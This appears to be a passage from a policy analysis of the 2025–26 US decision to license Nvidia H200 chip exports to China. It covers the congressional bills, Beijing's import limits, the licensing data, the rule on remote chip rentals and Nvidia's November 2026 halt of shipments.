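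Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 does not mention the H200 by name, but it warns against loosening the controls. It argues that clever methods cannot make up for a shortage of chips, because the experiments that lead to better methods need compute. It also addresses the administration's hope of spreading American technology abroad, arguing that if Chinese companies can meet demand at home with American chips, Huawei and Alibaba can use their own older chips to build cheap data centres in other countries. Huang had predicted nearly the reverse, that Huawei would win customers abroad if Nvidia stayed out of China, though both predictions depend on Huawei having chips to spare.

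The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers, which often charge less. According to the paper, those developers carry out "distillation attacks", using fake accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them. In the paper's preferred future, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. An American AI company would benefit from that even if the security argument were wrong.

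Amodei was also criticising one of Anthropic's own investors. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). The investment gave him a reason to keep quiet about Nvidia's sales, so his position is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

Huang answered in April 2026, telling Patel that the nuclear comparison was "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he also called it "stupid" in a talk at Stanford. His reason, according to dev.ua, was that Nvidia was not enriching uranium but selling a chip that China could eventually make for itself. He has a point about the analogy, because most buyers want AI chips for ordinary business and nuclear weapons have no such use. But Amodei's case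 was about the next few years, so China's eventual ability to make the chips does not answer it.

Sacks had already voiced doubts about the plan in December 2025, before Davos, when he said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If he was right, China's refusal would prevent both the harms Amodei feared and the benefits Sacks had promised.

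### Congress and the bills

Members of both parties objected within hours of Trump's post. A group of Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would help China's industry and military, Reuters reported. Moolenaar, one of the Republican China hawks who favour a harder line on Beijing, shared the military concern and warned Nvidia that China would copy its technology and then try to put the company out of business. The two parties' complaints overlapped enough for members of both to sponsor bills together.

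Lawmakers had already tried to restrict chip exports through the GAIN AI Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing and that negotiators removed it that December. McGuire traced the BIS rule's promise to protect American supply to the act, but unlike the act, the rule relies on the exporter's word.

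Four days before Trump's announcement, the senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. It would have made the Commerce Department refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those already allowed in China, for 30 months. That would have blocked the H200. Congress had not passed it by December 2026, and it was not among the three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to add to that year's defence bill:

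| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls |

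The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In July, Senator Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing called the plan to add all three measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

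The Chip Security Act responds to the problem that CNAS and IAPS had identified, but it leaves much to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including periodic inspection. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objected that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The bill requires only checks that are feasible when it takes effect, so officials could accept checks much weaker than continuous tracking. Even a reliable location check would not reveal who was renting a chip's computing power.

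The bills' prospects improved in November 2026, after news reports alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates said the reports made new limits more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed.

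Huang testified to Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Warren supported all three measures and said their purpose was to keep both chips and the equipment to make them out of China.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not voted on the final defence bill. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class chips but not the H200. BIS could continue to license H200 sales case by case unless Congress blocked them within its 30-day window.

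## What the first year of sales showed

By December 2026, Chinese companies had received few H200s, largely because the Chinese government restricted imports. The debate in Washington in the winter of 2025–26 had been about what would happen once China had large numbers of the chips.

### Beijing's limits on imports

Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Chinese commentators disagreed about whether they should buy them. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, follow the argument through state newspapers and other publications close to policymakers. Supporters of buying argued that China had enough engineers and plenty of uses for AI but lacked computing power, which slowed training and limited how widely companies could deploy their models. The business newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better for heavy training work.

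Opponents feared that Washington would cut off the supply again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around that chip. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. Others worried that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed large orders and feedback from users. Security suspicions also carried over from the H20 to the H200. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. An interviewee in People's Daily also warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers. American supporters of the sales had been citing the same lock-in as a benefit to the United States, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

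China's government allowed in only some of the chips. According to Wang and Delach, in early 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s and considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with each order. The companies did not immediately place orders, and in February the US State Department slowed the process by pressing for a security review and tighter conditions.

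By July Beijing's terms seem to have narrowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the same report.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first reported deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips and had to keep most of them outside the mainland. For most of the chips, this meant staying in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

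### Counting the chips

American officials approved far more chips than Beijing let in. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. Two months later, Reuters reported further approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips, including one for a unit of the telecoms company ZTE (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

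The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the department's licensing data on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China and officials approved about 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. That is about two-thirds of the 850,000 that CNAS estimated the volume cap would allow.

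EconoTimes (2026) reports that the entries in the data are labelled "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that "very few" chips had gone out under the licences and called the number "trivial". His count covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, the price implied by IAPS's revenue estimate, that would be about 80,000 H200s. Mainland prices from the previous autumn, before the resale market grew rapidly, suggest a similar number. An eight-chip H200 server cost around two million yuan (about $300,000) at the time, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server.

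In early November two people gave Reuters a much larger number, saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

| Date | H200s | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 400,000 | Purchases Beijing authorised for three companies |
| December 2025 – May 2026 | nearly 580,000 | Exports US officials approved |
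| Mid-July | "very few" | Shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong |
| July | under 200,000 | Total that Beijing might allow in |
| Late July – 25 October | roughly 80,000 | Nvidia's sales, estimated from revenue |
| Early November | about 10,000 each | Deliveries to several internet companies |
| Early November | about 600,000 | Stock waiting in Hong Kong |

Most of these figures are compatible. Nvidia could have sold 80,000 chips by late October, with some tens of thousands reaching the mainland and the rest held in Hong Kong. The exception is the stockpile of 600,000 chips. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them must have arrived in the following four months. At $30,000 each, they would have been worth about $18 billion. Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each for $2.4 billion to cover them all.

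One possibility is that Nvidia or its suppliers still owned most of the chips, so Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales. Another is that Reuters's sources were describing the chips companies had permission to buy, since 600,000 is close to the number of H200s Washington had approved by May. Smuggling is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because even the Supermicro case involved only $2.5 billion of servers. Nvidia's revenue is the most reliable figure, because the company reported it to investors, and it suggests sales of at most about 100,000 chips.

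US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so any licensed chips there have already passed the American checks. If the stockpile is real, the lack of permission from Beijing is the main thing keeping it out of mainland data centres.

Officials have not said how much the duty raised. Taking 25% of the $2.4 billion in sales would give a poor estimate, because importers pay the duty on a chip's customs value when it enters the United States. That value may differ from the sale price, and the payment may fall in a different quarter from the sale. Huang testified to House members on 1 December that Trump first proposed a 50% rate, Huang proposed 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. Nvidia's sales in the autumn quarter were running at close to the $10 billion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence had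 forecast, but the company stopped shipping soon afterwards.

### The effect on Chinese chipmakers

So few H200s reached the mainland that they can hardly have held back Huawei or its Chinese competitors. Only forecasts of China's 2026 chip output are available so far. CNAS expected the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, so 80,000 imported chips would have added about a fifth to China's new supply, even if all of them had crossed from Hong Kong. The reported stockpile of 600,000 would have added about one and a half times that forecast output.

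Chinese-made chips had not met the demand, although they may have had most of the customers. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than six million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips were offered for more than 20 million yuan. These prices count against James's view that the H200 had come too late because Chinese-made chips had already cornered the market.

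Chinese companies were also placing large orders for weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, for over $35 billion at list price. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the autumn quarter, though some of the cards may never be delivered.

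The prices and orders support the Institute for Progress's argument that imported H200s would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei chips. They also support Huang's claim that Chinese developers would rather use Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The administration had expected Huawei to lose customers because of that preference, but Beijing could prevent this by steering inference work to Chinese processors. Beijing was also subsidising the domestic industry by as much as $70 billion, according to Wang and Delach. Alibaba went ahead with its own high-end chip, the Zhenwu 810E, while Nvidia was still waiting for its licences.

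The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models is not yet a useful test of the policy. The H200s began to arrive in quantity only in the second half of 2026, and developers need months to install chips and train a large model on them. Chinese companies were also using Nvidia chips they had smuggled in or rented abroad, so it would be hard to credit any improvement in their models to the H200.

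### How officials handled the licences

The January rule let officials refuse any application, and critics had doubted they would. In the first six months, officials approved about a quarter of the chips companies asked to ship. Nvidia described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". The low share suggests some restraint, although some of the other applications may still have been pending.

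Officials also appear to have put speed ahead of scrutiny. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other government departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

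The Commerce Department does not appear to have answered that allegation directly. Its closest reply is its statement on the House data, which does not address whether Kessler overrode objections. In it, the department said that its approach rested on the January rule and that the rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

The approved buyers included four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Together they account for 31% of the chips approved. McGuire called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. He spoke of chips "shipped", but the data covered only approvals. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after officials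 had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

A smaller case raises more doubt about the checks on buyers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times reported that the department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted firm Wise Road, to assemble H200 servers. If the report is right, officials overlooked problems that a visit to the office and a search of the company's business links would have exposed.

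Screening against blacklists also works only if the government keeps them up to date. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the department had added no Chinese companies to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were holding back more than 100 additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

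None of this establishes that the Chinese military used a licensed H200. The licensing data list the approved buyers but not who used the chips afterwards. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, which would make the final users harder to trace.

### Renting newer chips abroad

While Washington argued over the H200, Chinese companies could use better chips without importing them. Export controls mainly covered the physical movement of chips, so a Chinese developer could, for example, rent Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models over the internet. In an April statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026), two Republican chairmen named remote access, along with smuggling and distillation, as ways China was trying to win the AI race.

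Some Chinese companies may also have owned Blackwell chips abroad. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole allowing their foreign subsidiaries to acquire the chips. At the July hearing Bill Huizenga, a Republican, complained that the guidance let the companies keep chips they had obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that companies without a licence for the chips should report the violation themselves.

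The best-known rental company is Singapore-based Megaspeed, which rents Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into the suspected diversion. Renting out chips was a separate activity that the rules had largely not restricted.

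In mid-November the administration restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies according to a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

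The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips serving such customers. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 760 of them would reach it. A B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and three times as many at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 chips

A Chinese company could therefore still rent about 220 B300s, enough to fill 27 eight-chip servers, from a data centre with no other Chinese customers. That would support experiments or a modest service but is far too few to train a leading model. The rule also counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. Separate sites might each stay below the limit, however, and enforcement depends on what the supplier knows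 about its customers.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but qualifying American companies are exempt. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals are contestable, so the status of existing contracts may be disputed.

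The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote this rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026), although BIS would normally write such a rule. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

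It is unclear how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, so it cannot be compared with that of the H200s they received. However, renting gave them access to Blackwell chips, which are better than H200s and which the administration had refused to sell. The January rule excluded Chinese companies' overseas data centres from the easier H200 licensing, but those companies could still rent newer chips in the same countries for another ten months.

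### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included no such sales. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's restrictions are one plausible cause, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong if buyers could not take them to the mainland. US politics may also have played a part. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan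 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Caixin judged that the new management was clearly more cautious about China.

The administration has not withdrawn the January rule, and the Commerce Department defended it two days after Kress spoke. AMD said only that it complied with US export law and did not announce a halt of its own. US officials had prepared for a Chinese response to the remote-access rule, which came out just before Trump was due to meet Xi, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Beijing has since directed its criticism at the chip measures planned for the US defence bill.

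Huang still defended the trade in his testimony on 1 December, calling the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us". He valued the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. Asked about selling Blackwell chips there too, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25%.
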